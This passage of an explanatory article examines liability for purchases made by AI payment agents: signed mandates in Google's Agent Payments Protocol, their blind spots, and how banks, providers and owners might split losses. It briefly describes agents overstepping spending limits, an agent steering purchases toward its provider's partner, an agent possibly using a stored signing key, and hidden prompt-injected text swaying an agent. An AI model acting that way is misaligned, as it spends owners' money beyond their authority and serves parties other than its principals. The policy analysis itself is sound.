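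Existing defenses against false fraud claims were designed for customers who deny any connection to a purchase. Visa's Compelling Evidence 3.0 program helps merchants show that a cardholder took part in an online purchase that the cardholder now calls fraud. It links the disputed purchase to earlier ones the cardholder never questioned, for example through the same device. This evidence is much less useful against a customer who falsely claims to have told their agent not to buy anything, because that customer already admits the connection.

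The merchant, bank or provider would need evidence of what the customer told the agent. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) covers a November conference discussion of how banks could verify those instructions.

### How signed records help

Google's Agent Payments Protocol produces this kind of evidence by having people and companies sign *mandates*, which are digital records of what they agreed to. Suppose an owner wants a flight to Lisbon in May for less than $400, and is happy for the agent to book it while they sleep:

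1. The agent turns the request into an intent mandate, which lists the conditions: a flight to Lisbon, in May, up to $400.
2. The owner reads the mandate and approves it on their phone. The phone signs it with a secret key that should never leave the device.
3. The agent finds a flight for $380. A cart mandate records the exact flight, the seller and the price.
4. Before the money moves, the companies handling the payment can check the signatures and compare the cart with the owner's conditions.

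A signature is a number calculated from the secret key and the contents of the record. Anyone with the matching public key can check it. If somebody changes $400 to $900 after the owner signs, the check fails. The protocol therefore lets a bank confirm what the owner's phone signed without trusting the agent, the provider or the merchant.

If the agent books a $700 flight, the mandates show that it exceeded the $400 limit, and the owner shouldn't have to argue about it. If the agent books the $380 flight and the owner later claims they never wanted to go to Lisbon, the merchant can produce the signed conditions. Without such a record, Suresh writes, a dispute becomes "a coin flip," and card issuers tend to side with the cardholder.

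### What signed records can't show

A signed record shows what the owner approved, which may differ from what they asked for. If the owner says "find a cheap laptop for my daughter, she's 13," the agent might misunderstand and write "one laptop, up to $1,500." If the owner taps "approve" without reading closely and a $1,450 laptop arrives, the record makes it look as though the agent did exactly what it was told.

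FBT Gibbons calls payments like this "misauthorized", meaning that the agent stayed within its settings but not within what the user expected. The firm thinks they may become one of the most important sources of disputes. A signed record could make things worse for these users, because it gives the other side strong evidence about the agent's settings rather than about what the user expected.

A record also can't show that the agent ignored a condition that was never recorded. If the owner said "nothing with a layover" but the mandate omits that condition, a flight with two layovers will pass every check. Checking the mandate also wouldn't catch the agent in Riedl and Desai's example, which favored its provider's partner but stayed within the user's price limit.

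Manipulation of the agent is a harder problem. FBT Gibbons writes that the mandates counter prompt injection that could alter the purchase as it passes between computer systems. They do protect against changes made after signing, but not against hidden text that sways the agent beforehand, as in *Whispers of Wealth*.

Even the owner's approval can be doubtful. A key that needs a fingerprint is good evidence that a person was present, but a key stored on a computer the agent controls is not, because the agent may be able to use it. An agent that logs in to a bank with a shared password creates no mandates.

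Keeping the owner's original words alongside the mandate would help with misunderstandings, because a reviewer could see that the agent, not the owner, turned "cheap" into "$1,500". TinyFish also wants dispute files to include how the agent interpreted the owner's conditions and why it chose one option over another. The interpretation would be more useful than the agent's stated reasons, which are weak evidence. Conversations may reveal an illness or a divorce, so a reviewer should see only the part about the purchase.

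If a provider can't produce a record of the owner's words and the signed conditions, the law should require it to accept the owner's version of events unless other evidence contradicts it. This rule could give providers a reason to keep good records.

### Who should pay?

According to PYMNTS, an enforcement attorney from New York told the November conference that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. That is probably right for overreach. The provider chooses the model, tests it, sets the limits it can't cross and can improve it for every user at once. The owner can do little except write clearer instructions, and the bank and merchant usually can't see those instructions.

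Providers could fairly object that they might have to raise prices, or ask for approval so often that the agent saves no time. They also can't control everything, since a user may connect the agent to tools the provider has never seen. And some agents have no provider in the relevant sense, because the owner downloaded a free model and runs it at home. In that case only the owner chose the agent's limits, so it's hard to justify charging anyone else for its overreach unless a bank ignored a limit it had agreed to enforce.

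Few owners would pursue a provider themselves over $2,000, so the better model is the European rule for payment initiation services, under which the bank refunds the customer and then collects from the company responsible. Without contracts or a legal right to collect, banks would have a strong reason to block every agent. The Consumer Bankers Association suggests private rules that would bind banks, merchants and developers, which could supply those contracts sooner than new legislation. Consumer representatives would need to help write the rules, since the companies could otherwise agree to leave the loss with the user.

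In the running example, suppose the owner had connected the agent through a provider that has a contract with the bank, and had limited the agent to paying four household bills. On Monday, the owner notices a strange payee. The agent sends that payee $2,000 on Tuesday and $1,500 on Thursday, and the owner calls on Friday.

If the agent overreached, the owner would pay at most $500 because of the delay, just as they would after a stolen login. The bank would refund the other $3,000 and collect it from the provider. But if the bank had agreed to enforce the four-payee limit and let the payments through anyway, it would bear the $3,000 itself.

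If a criminal manipulated the agent, the owner would still pay at most $500. The bank that held the criminal's account could owe half of the $3,000, as in the UK, and the provider the other half.

If the agent made a mistake, the recipient should return the money. If the recipient has spent it, who bears the loss would depend on the record. The provider would pay if the owner had named the right payee and the agent chose another. The owner would pay if the instruction fit both payees equally well and, when the agent asked which one was meant, the owner told it to pick.

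Saturday's $1,000 would fall on the bank in all three cases, because the owner had already told it to stop the agent.
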